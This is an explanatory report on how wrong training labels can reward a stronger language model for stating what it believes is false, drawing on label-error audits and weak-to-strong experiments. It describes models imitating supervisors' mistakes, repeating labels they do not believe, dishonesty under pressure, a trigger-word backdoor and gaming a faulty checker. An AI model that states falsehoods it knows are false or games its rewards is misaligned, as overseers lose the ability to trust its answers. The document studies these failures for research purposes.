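# Wrong factual labels and stronger models: when training rewards a model for stating what it believes is false

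## What happens when a label is wrong and the model knows it

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and the model gets most of its factual knowledge this way. They then train it on a much smaller set of material that has been judged, such as questions with approved answers, statements marked true or false, and replies with scores. Researchers call each judgement a label, and they call the person or less capable model that gives it the supervisor. Supervisors make mistakes, and if the model already had the right answer, training on a wrong label pushes it towards a falsehood it could have avoided.

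The statement "We only use 10% of our brain" is false, but plenty of educated people accept it. In *Neuromyths in Education*, Dekker, Lee and colleagues (2012) asked 242 teachers in the UK and the Netherlands to mark 32 statements about the brain as "correct", "incorrect" or "do not know". This one was marked correct by 48% of the British teachers and 46% of the Dutch. The teachers were volunteers with an interest in the subject, much like the people a developer might hire to check educational answers.

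Language models do better than educators on such statements. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, tested three free chatbots of early 2025 on Dekker's list and four other myths. The chatbots misjudged 26 to 27% of the myths, while educators in most surveys misjudge 40 to 60%. Moeller and Spitzer (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?*, give the 10% claim as an example of a myth that the models catch when asked directly. If a teacher labels that claim "true", and the label goes into the training data of a model that would have answered "false", the result is a detectable label error, meaning a wrong label on a question that the model can answer correctly.

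### How training rewards the wrong answer

In its simplest form, fine-tuning is further training on pairs of questions and answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the training algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labelled answer. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss. Suppose the right answer is "false", and the model gives 97% to "false" and 3% to "true". If the label is "false", the loss is about 0.03 (using natural logarithms) and the model barely changes. A wrong label of "true" raises the loss to about 3.5 and causes a much larger adjustment. The more confident a model is in the right answer, the larger the adjustment a single wrong label causes.

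When training uses ratings instead of labels, the model writes its own answer, the supervisor scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Often a second model, trained to predict the supervisor's scores, does the scoring. A rater who believes the 10% figure will give a lower score to a reply that corrects it than to one that builds on it. But a rating can reward a falsehood only after the model has produced it, whereas a label supplies the false answer itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward signals, therefore calls a mistaken reward "exploitable" only if the model produces the behavior that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

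### Truthfulness and honesty

In everyday speech the two words nearly coincide. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate them, with a third term to connect them:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that states only what it believes will state only truths if all its beliefs are true. An honest system can still be wrong when it holds a false belief, like the teacher who sincerely marks the 10% statement correct.

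Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard that a regulator might enforce, because anyone can check a statement against the facts without a theory of how the system works inside. A test of honesty has to establish what the system believes, and a developer could evade it by making the system too opaque for anyone to tell. Labelers are in the same position as the regulator. They can look up whether people use only a tenth of their brains, but nothing in the model's reply shows whether the model believes what it says.

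Supervisors check whether a model's answers are true, which also rewards honesty as long as the supervisor is right and the model knows the answer. But a mistaken supervisor is really checking whether the model agrees with them, so a model that honestly gives the true answer is marked wrong. It can match the label only by stating something it does not believe or by changing its belief.

Models that know more facts are not necessarily more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared what models say under pressure to mislead with what the same models say in neutral settings. Across 27 models, the amount of computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Pressure in a prompt differs from a wrong label in training, but the result does show that a high score on factual questions is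 not enough to conclude that a model is honest.

### Ignoring the label, repeating it, believing it

After training on the wrong label, the model that used to answer "false" may be in any of three states.

| Result of training | What the model now states | What it believes | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the label | The 10% claim is false | It is false | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the label without believing it | The 10% claim is true | It is false | No | No |
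| Comes to believe the label | The 10% claim is true | It is true | No | Yes |

A model trained on a wrong label may not learn to give the wrong answer. If most labels agree with what the model already knows, "answer correctly" is a simple rule that fits nearly all of them, and a model that learns this rule won't reproduce the few wrong ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an early set of experiments in which weak models supervised stronger ones, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did.

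A model can also repeat a wrong answer without believing it, at least when researchers deliberately train it to. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and could usually still recover the right answer from the models' internal activity.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false versions of news events. Most of the models came to represent the falsehood as true when the training text described a coherent world in which the event had happened. Evans and colleagues had already given a reason why training might change a model's beliefs in this way. If training rewards both a false statement and honesty, a model can earn both rewards by believing the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Adding a stricter honesty check on top of wrong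 labels could therefore turn a model that misreports its beliefs into one that is sincerely mistaken.

A supervisor who looks only at answers can't tell whether a model believes a wrong label or is only repeating it. A model that is only repeating the label may give the true answer in another setting, and a researcher may be able to elicit it, but if the belief itself has changed, better questions won't recover the true answer.

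### What counts as a belief

Telling these cases apart requires a definition of "belief" for language models. Philosophers disagree about whether these models believe anything in the human sense. Most experimenters set that dispute aside and use a working definition in which a belief is whatever the model consistently treats as true across settings where nothing pushes it towards a particular answer.

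Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its answers. They posed 16 differently framed requests (probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions, bets) about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. From some of a model's answers they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. It therefore seems fair to say that strong models, the ones that can know better than their supervisors, have beliefs, at least on yes-or-no matters. However, the inferred beliefs shifted as a model reasoned through a case.

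The most direct way to estimate a model's belief is to ask neutrally and more than once. Ren and colleagues asked the model about each proposition three times without pressure, added two indirect questions where the answer was a plain yes or no, and recorded "no belief" if the replies disagreed. Neutral wording matters. The chatbots in Richter's study did far worse when a teacher's request took a myth for granted, such as a request for exercises to unlock the other 90% of the brain. They failed to flag the misconception in 51 to 66% of replies, but in only 14 to 24% when they were also instructed to correct unsupported assumptions. The chatbots mostly had the knowledge, even though their first replies didn't show it. Asking is less reliable after fine-tuning, because training on wrong labels may also have changed the answer to the neutral question.

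A researcher can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to offered answers instead of its written reply. These sometimes show a preference that doesn't appear in the text. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found models that wrote false answers freely while their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true ones. But probabilities are also outputs, so they change with wording and format, and training can shift them.

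The remaining method is to look inside. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activity, using statements whose truth is already established, and then applies to new statements. Probes promise access to what a model holds true whatever it says, and they can mislead in at least three ways:

- The probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the possibility that truth probes follow coherence or likelihood.
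- It may have picked up the coming answer. If every training example shows the model answering truthfully, then "what is true" and "what the model is about to say" are the same label, and no amount of such data can separate them, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out.
- Fine-tuning may have moved the signal. A weaker mark of falsity afterwards could reflect a changed belief, or only a changed internal code that the old instrument no longer reads; *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) checks for this by refitting its instrument to each trained model.

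Each method can fail on its own, so agreement between them is better evidence than a clear result from any one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a similar proposal by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein that a belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform across contexts and actually used when the model decides something. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement on research aims, calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. That would be too pessimistic for the 10% claim, since a strong model's view of it is easy to establish before training starts, though harder to establish afterwards.

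### Why mistakes favour a model that predicts the supervisor

The best-known argument about wrong labels is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what will happen and what the cameras will show. Its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the footage, label the answers, and train the reporter on those labels.

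Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the footage. As long as people judge every scene in the training set correctly, the two give identical answers and have identical loss. When a thief later fools the camera, the translator reports the theft but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

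If people make any mistakes in the training labels, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator, because it copies the mistakes while the translator gives the true answers. In a sense, the simulator is the right answer to the training problem, since people produced the labels and the simulator reproduces how they did it. An appendix to the report concludes that the two would stay tied only if the labels had "zero systematic error".

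The argument applies to factual labels with little change. A model like the translator answers "false" to the 10% claim because the claim is false, while a model like the simulator answers "true" because a teacher would. This second habit is called supervisor imitation. It can arise without any intention to please, because it is the policy with the lowest loss.

Christiano and colleagues put data errors in an appendix because they thought the problem tractable. Training favours some solutions for reasons other than low loss, and a bias towards the translator would survive some bad labels. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach honest reporting, training could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest penalising only answers that a person confidently judges wrong, training a critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and finding the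 few labels that determine which solution training favours, then checking or discarding them. But they stress that perfect labels would not be enough, because the simulator could match the translator's loss and training could still produce it.

To imitate a supervisor, a model has to represent the supervisor's misconceptions as well as the facts. This seems unlikely to stop a language model, because it was first trained to predict what people write, including their misconceptions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports the encouraging result that strong models tended not to copy weak models' errors, but acknowledges that this may not carry over to human supervisors, whom strong models should be very good at imitating.

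### A thousand questions

How much a model gains by imitating wrong labels depends on the kind of error. Nobody could predict a random error, such as a slip of the hand, from the question. A systematic error is predictable from the question. For example, a supervisor who believes the 10% figure will label that statement wrongly every time. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, makes nearly the same distinction between "instance-independent" and "instance-dependent" noise, and notes that most methods had dealt only with instance-independent noise.

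Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 true/false statements and gets 100 wrong, 80 through misconceptions and 20 through slips. A model that knows every answer and states it will match 900 labels. A model that answers as the supervisor normally would repeats the 80 errors caused by misconceptions but not the 20 slips, so it matches 980. The second model matches 80 more labels than the first, even though it gets 80 statements wrong and the first gets all 1,000 right.

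The truthful model also has the higher loss. If each model uses the single confidence level that matches its record, 90% for the truthful model and 98% for the imitator, their total losses are about 325 and 98. The truthful model could reduce its loss to about 152 by lowering its confidence to 50% on exactly the 80 affected statements and staying near 98% on the rest. But it would have to know which statements the supervisor gets wrong, and a model that knows this already has most of what it needs to imitate the supervisor.

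With enough passes over the data, a large model can also memorise the 20 slips, or even all 100 errors, as a list of exceptions. Memorising slips doesn't help it predict the labels on new questions, but learning a misconception does, because the same supervisor will repeat it there.

The reason for the difference is a short piece of calculus. Let *e* be the probability that the label on a given question is wrong, and *q* the probability that the model puts on the true answer. The expected loss, known as cross-entropy, is

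L(q) = −(1 − e) ln q − e ln(1 − q)

The slope of the expected loss is −(1 − *e*)/*q* + *e*/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = 1 − *e*. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum. The model therefore does best when its confidence in the truth, *q*, equals the share of labels that are right, 1 − *e*.

For random error, *e* is the same small number on every question. Twenty errors among 920 statements give an *e* of about 2.2%, so the best confidence in the truth is 97.8%. Even at an error rate of 49%, the truth still gets the most confidence, at 51%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, that given enough data, suitable neural networks reach the best possible decisions despite evenly spread errors, as long as the error rate stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible answers. With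 four options, even if 74% of the labels were wrong, the true answer would still have 26% of the labels and each wrong answer less than 25%, because the errors are spread evenly.

Systematic errors are concentrated on particular statements. On the 80 affected statements *e* is close to one and the best *q* is close to zero, so the model that minimises the loss states the falsehood with near certainty. The average error rate of 10% over the whole set hides this. The model's top answer becomes false only when *e* passes one half on that particular question, and a predictable error can stay below that level. If three labellers in ten share a misconception, the best confidence in the truth is 70% and the top answer is still correct. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a similar result, that error rates can vary from case to case and still leave the best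 classifier unchanged.

In Dekker's survey, 48% of British teachers marked the claim that we use only 10% of our brain as correct, 26% marked it incorrect and the rest did not know. If only definite verdicts become labels, about 65% of them are wrong. Because that is more than half, the answer with the lowest loss is "true". The same holds for the Dutch teachers, but only narrowly, at 46% to 42%. Adding labellers would not help, since a majority vote of five such British teachers, judging independently, would be wrong 76% of the time. The same vote would cut a 2% rate of random slips to less than one in 10,000.

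Ratings behave in a similar way. *Checking the Checkers* describes a faulty reward by two rates, the share of incorrect answers it rewards (the false-reward rate) and the share of correct answers it rejects (the rejection rate). On average, a correct answer earns one minus the rejection rate, and an incorrect answer earns the false-reward rate. Random mistakes shrink the gap between these averages, which slows learning, but correct answers still earn more as long as the two rates add up to less than one. When a rater has a misconception, both rates are near one on the questions the misconception affects, so incorrect answers earn more than correct ones on those questions.

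Experiments with automatic checkers support the claim that the pattern of wrong rewards matters. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports earlier arithmetic experiments in which the damage depended on the pattern of the false rewards rather than their overall rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker built to wrongly reward answers containing the word "python". When the trick always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the model stopped using the trick. Those checkers still gave correct answers full reward, so the model could always earn it honestly, whereas a rater who believes the 10% figure gives the correct answer no reward.

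## How often factual labels are wrong

The harm wrong labels can do depends on how common they are and how many fall on questions the model could have answered. Most of the evidence on how common they are comes from test sets, the collections of questions and approved answers that researchers use to compare models. These answers are factual labels, and outsiders have had good reason to check them because many developers report scores on the same few tests.

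### Audits of answer keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a model's predictions to flag labels that looked wrong, then had five paid online workers review each flagged example. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches, and averaged at least 3.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because the workers reviewed only the flagged examples.

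Many of these errors had no clear correction. In a set of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 labels but agreed on a replacement for only 1,428 of them. For the rest, they couldn't agree, or they thought that both labels fitted or that neither did. So 5.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful, but only 2.9% had a definite better answer that a model could know.

Most of those sets ask what a picture shows or whether a review is favourable. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is closer to this report's subject. It has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, tracing them to their original source where possible. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were flawed, but only 1.42%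 of all questions had a key that marked a wrong option when a right one was available. Another 0.62% had no right option, 1.54% had several, and 2.91% had an unclear question or unclear options.

Error rates varied widely by subject. Of the 100 virology questions, 57 were flawed, including 33 with the wrong option marked as correct. College chemistry had 21 wrong keys, while nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no flaws. Going by these samples, virology and college chemistry account for about 38% of MMLU's wrong keys but only 2% of its questions. Many of the virology questions were simple, such as identifying the description of a pandemic, and Gema and colleagues suspect that software extracted the answers incorrectly from a textbook.

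Exams that teachers write for students have wrong answer keys too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, found two among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam, and none among 48 questions in two other exams. One of the wrong keys listed three sampling methods as "simple random, stratified, convenience" when the correct order was stratified, simple random, convenience. The study rechecked a key only when at most one model had matched it, so it would have missed any wrong key that several models matched.

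### Tests built from questions that models fail

Audits of Humanity's Last Exam have found much higher error rates. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions, all of which leading models had failed. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own software. About 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

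Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with the key on about 15% of questions across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. When they let a single dissenting reviewer flag a question, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The two sides seem to differ mainly over how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. Phan and colleagues had already offered a bounty for finding errors, and they announced a version of the exam they would keep updating.

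The selection rule helps explain why the rate is so high. A question is selected when the models' answers differ from the key, and a wrong key produces a difference even if the question is easy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. It fails 98 of those, and it also appears to fail the 20 with wrong keys, assuming its answers never match them. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 2% of the candidates to 17% of the 118 selected. If the model answered 98% of the 980 correctly, the share would be about half.

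*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect with photographs. It tested 36 models that had not been used in the screening. They got only 22% of the surviving pictures right, and 48% of their errors were on pictures with wrong labels. They got 44% right on the surviving pictures with verified labels.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that didn't pass unchanged had wrong answers, since the reviewers passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and they revised some questions only to repair the explanation. But among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 37% had an invalid answer, usually because it was incorrect.

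### From test sets to training data

None of these audits examined the labels that a leading developer trains its models on, so any figure for those labels is an extrapolation. Answer keys for test sets probably get more scrutiny than most training labels, and Northcutt and colleagues note that practitioners' data are often noisier than curated test sets. MMLU's questions came from textbooks, quizzes and exam papers. A developer who gathers training questions from similar sources should expect a similar rate of mistakes, clustered wherever the questions or answers were extracted incorrectly. But developers can spend more on cleaning their data than the students who assembled MMLU could.

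The error rates from Humanity's Last Exam shouldn't carry over to ordinary training data, because the exam's selection rule concentrated the errors. They may be more relevant to a developer who builds a training set from the questions its current model gets wrong. This is a tempting way to find material the model can still learn from, but it would concentrate wrong labels in the same way.

Wrong test keys may also have got into training data directly. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models matched the key on flawed questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. They took this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the test. The evidence is weak because most of the flawed questions had several right options (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), and a model could match the key on those just by knowing the subject.

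### Human ratings of model replies

Rating a reply is harder than checking an exam answer, because a single reply can contain many claims. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write in different styles, for example authoritatively or cautiously. Paid online workers then marked each reply for several kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers marked 300 replies themselves for comparison. These are the shares of replies that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

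| Style of reply | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, they missed about four in five of the factually wrong replies when the models had no style instruction, about nine in ten when the replies were assertive, and just over four in ten when the replies were cautious. Hosking and colleagues' percentages are rough because they rest on about 60 replies for each style, and the researchers acknowledge that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased. But a gap of 16 or 22 percentage points is too big to be explained by the small sample.

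Raters can agree and still be wrong. Several raters marked the same 200 pairs of replies, and Hosking and colleagues scored their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score was 0.94 for whether a reply refused the request and 0.64 for whether it contained factual errors. Two raters who overlook the same error count as agreeing, so even 0.64 may overstate how accurately they identify errors.

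Workers' general impressions of a reply also affected how they judged its facts. They marked a reply as factually wrong more often when it was written for a different request from the one shown, although its facts were the same. A separate group of workers gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 5, the type of rating that developers often use in training. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did. Assertive replies tended to score higher (the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68), though better replies may also sound more assertive.

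More careful rating tasks can also produce wrong labels. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters researched one sentence at a time, and the rules defined a factual claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. A rater who follows that rule perfectly will still approve a false claim that no reputable source has contradicted yet.

### Errors that the model could have avoided

The rate of detectable label errors is the product of two probabilities:

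P(detectable error) = P(label wrong) × P(model right, given that the label is wrong)

If 6% of labels are wrong and a strong model answers 70% of those questions correctly, then 0.06 × 0.70 = 0.042, or 4.2%, of all labels push the model away from a correct answer it already had. In a set of 1,000 questions, that would be 42 labels. The other 18 wrong labels fall on questions that the model also gets wrong.

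A model's overall score is a poor guide to the 70%. People often mislabel questions because they are difficult, and a model that learned from human writing may share the labeller's misconception. Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined 998 cases from cybersecurity tests in which at least half of the models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. An automated check found that the key was wrong in 24% of them and right in 65%, and most of the rest were uncertain.

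MMLU's overall error rate of 6.49% is too high to use in the formula, because most of the flawed questions had no single right option for a model to choose. Only the 1.42% of questions with a wrong key and an available right answer can be detectable errors, so even a model that knew every answer would detect no more than that.

*HLE-Verified* comes closest to measuring both parts of the formula. Zhai and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had revised. The models scored 8 to 20% on the original versions and 43 to 52% on the revised ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest revised score, rising from 14% to 52%. Its score on the whole text-only exam rose from 33% to 43%. A 38-point gain on the revised questions thus raised the overall score by 10 points, which implies that those questions made up about 26% of the exam.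 Multiplying 26% by 52% gives a detectable rate of about 14%. Counting only the net gain, which leaves out questions where the model already matched the original key, gives about 10%.

Both figures are probably too high. Some revisions changed the question, and a model that can answer the revised version might not have been able to answer the original. Models also helped propose and check the new answers, which could have biased the revised key towards the answers models tend to produce.

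GPT-5.2 did better on the revised questions (52%) than on the corrected exam as a whole (43%), and so did the other models. That fits the explanation that some fairly easy questions got into the exam only because their answer keys were wrong. For an ordinary bank of exam questions, MMLU's ceiling of 1.4% seems a better guide than 10 or 14%, at least on average. The rate could be far higher in a badly extracted subject like virology. If a model correctly answered 90% of the virology questions with wrong keys, nearly 30% of that subject's labels would be detectable errors.

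We can't yet do the same calculation for human ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers rated at least 16% of the default-style replies factually sound when the researchers judged them wrong. That is a high rate of wrong labels, but Hosking and colleagues did not test whether the models knew their replies contained errors.

### Which errors follow a pattern

None of these audits measured how many factual errors are systematic, meaning predictable enough that training on them rewards a model for imitating the supervisor. But their examples give some idea of which causes tend to produce such errors.

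Misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, are the clearest case of predictable errors. An error can also be predictable because many people rely on the same bad source. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after being punctured in a sterile environment, and the answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse concluded that the one-hour limit in the US pharmacy standard applied to vials, and that an ampoule should be used immediately. It identified a slide in a public presentation as the likely source of the confusion, and found that AI research tools often repeated the same wrong answer. A model trained on that label could easily predict it.

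Outdated facts cause similar errors, because a supervisor who relies on an old textbook will give the old answer whenever the topic comes up. Gema and colleagues found machine-learning questions in MMLU that relied on past knowledge, and warned that the accounting questions could go out of date if standards changed. These errors should become easier to detect as newer models learn the newer facts and the labels stay the same.

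Ambiguity is the most common flaw in MMLU questions. Of the flawed questions, 45% are worded unclearly and another 24% have several right options. Whether the labels for ambiguous questions follow a pattern depends on how the supervisor resolves the ambiguity. For example, the labels for MMLU's law questions are based on US law, even when the question doesn't specify a jurisdiction. A model can learn this convention without having to state anything it believes is false.

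Copying mistakes are usually random, because nothing in a question shows that someone typed C instead of B. A fault that affects a whole source is harder to classify. A model trained on enough virology questions could learn that the labels in that subject are unreliable, but it could predict the wrong answers only if the fault followed a rule, such as always marking the option after the correct one.

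Some errors come from one person's faulty reasoning. *HLE-Verified* describes a question about speeding up language models by having one model draft text and another decide which parts to accept. The question was how much of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The right answer is all of it, but the answer key gave a slightly lower amount because its author had confused the theory with small rounding differences in the hardware. Another author might never make that mistake, so a model would gain little from learning it.

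The audits also give mixed evidence on how many of the errors follow a pattern. Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in their sets were mostly systematic. For example, labellers confuse a tiger with a cheetah much more often than with a CD player. They also found that larger image models reproduced these errors more than smaller ones did, scoring higher against the original wrong labels and lower against the corrected ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports the opposite for language models, possibly because the image models learned their categories from the labels, whereas a language model has most of its factual knowledge before it is trained on any.

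Humanity's Last Exam probably understates the share of systematic errors. If an answer key repeated a misconception that the models shared, their answers matched the key and the selection rule removed the question. The models therefore did not predict most of the wrong keys that remained, at least when they were trying to answer correctly. Ordinary training data isn't filtered this way, so it can still contain misconceptions that people and models share.

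### What changes as models improve

If the labels stay the same, a better model can detect more of their errors. Suppose 6% of labels are wrong. A model that answers 70% of the mislabeled questions correctly can detect errors in 4.2% of all labels, and one that answers 95% correctly can detect errors in 5.7%. This rate can't exceed the share of all labels that are wrong and belong to questions with a definite right answer.

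As models master one set of questions, however, developers move on to harder ones, where supervisors make more mistakes and the model is less likely to know the answer. The first change raises the detectable rate and the second lowers it, so the rate could rise or fall from one generation of models to the next.

As a model improves, wrong labels make up a larger share of the labels it disagrees with in a given set. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, that share rose from 17% to about half as the model's accuracy rose from 90% to 98%. Training pushes hardest where a model confidently disagrees with a label, so when a model already knows nearly all the answers, much of the remaining training pushes it to give up correct ones.

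## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A model under pressure to give up a correct answer may still keep it. To measure how often it does, researchers need a supervisor that makes mistakes, a student that knows better, and true answers for scoring both. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, arranged this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model as the supervisor. Their method has three steps:

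1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, then fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy, the "strong ceiling", estimates what the student could have done with a perfect supervisor.

All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

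The researchers summarised each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student's PGR is 0 if it is no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches its ceiling. In a side experiment on naming the objects in photographs, an old image model called AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on true labels reached 74.9%, which is its ceiling. Its PGR is 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. A less capable student reached 60.7% but had a PGR of 58%, because its ceiling was 63.7%. PGR measures how much of the gap between the supervisor and its own ceiling a student closes, so a higher PGR doesn't mean a student is more accurate than another.

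### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

All 22 language tasks were yes-or-no questions. Some were factual, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question was correct. Students almost always beat their supervisors. The largest students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with better ones.

In the chess experiments, students had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. These models had seen games between good players in pretraining, and training on bad labels made them worse at using what they had learned.

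Students did worst at reward modelling, in which they learn to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use such models to score replies during reinforcement learning. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the students did so much worse on reward modelling than on the language tasks.

### How often students copy mistakes

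With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. Real training stops long before this point, so how many of the mistakes a student copies depends partly on how long it trains.

In the reward modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy on true labels rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. Ordinary overfitting comes from memorising repeated examples, but these students had seen each example at most once, so they must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions. The fall is good evidence that training on wrong labels reduces a model's accuracy, since the same student was more accurate earlier in the run.

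The language tasks followed a similar pattern. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised the typical PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding that point requires true labels. A developer with only the supervisor's labels could stop when agreement with those labels peaked, which left PGR about 10 points below its level at the best point.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that agrees with it on 85 must be repeating at least 15 of its 30 mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes in all three kinds of task.

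Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. This was surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The researchers suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Part of the trend probably has a simpler explanation, which is that larger students know more right answers. When a small student repeats a supervisor's mistake, it may not know the right answer either, and the agreement figures do not distinguish this from copying.

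The students' internal activity still contained the true answers after training on weak labels. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on true labels was right 72% of the time when applied to the original model and 78% when applied to the same model after fine-tuning on weak labels. The fine-tuned student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's. Some of the probe's advantage must come from the true labels used to train it, but the result suggests a student can state the supervisor's answer while still representing the right one.

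### Errors that are easy to predict

Other supervisors may make mistakes that are easier to copy than a small model's, so Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors. In one experiment, they recorded a mid-sized model's internal activity on each science question as a long list of numbers. The supervisors were simple classifiers that used only the first part of the list. The student used the whole list, so it could reproduce any rule a supervisor had learned.

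These students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then replaced the labels with true ones and flipped enough at random to keep the error rate the same, so nothing in the questions predicted the errors. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the expected loss calculation predicts.

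Full fine-tuning gave similar results. When the label flips followed an easily learned rule, with the researchers flipping the labels on the longest questions, students overfitted much faster than they did with a real weak supervisor. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

The most extreme test added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's label and asked what the student thought, so the student could match every label by copying a word from the question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Few real supervisors are that easy to copy, but the test shows that a strong model's knowledge gives it little protection when matching the supervisor is trivial.

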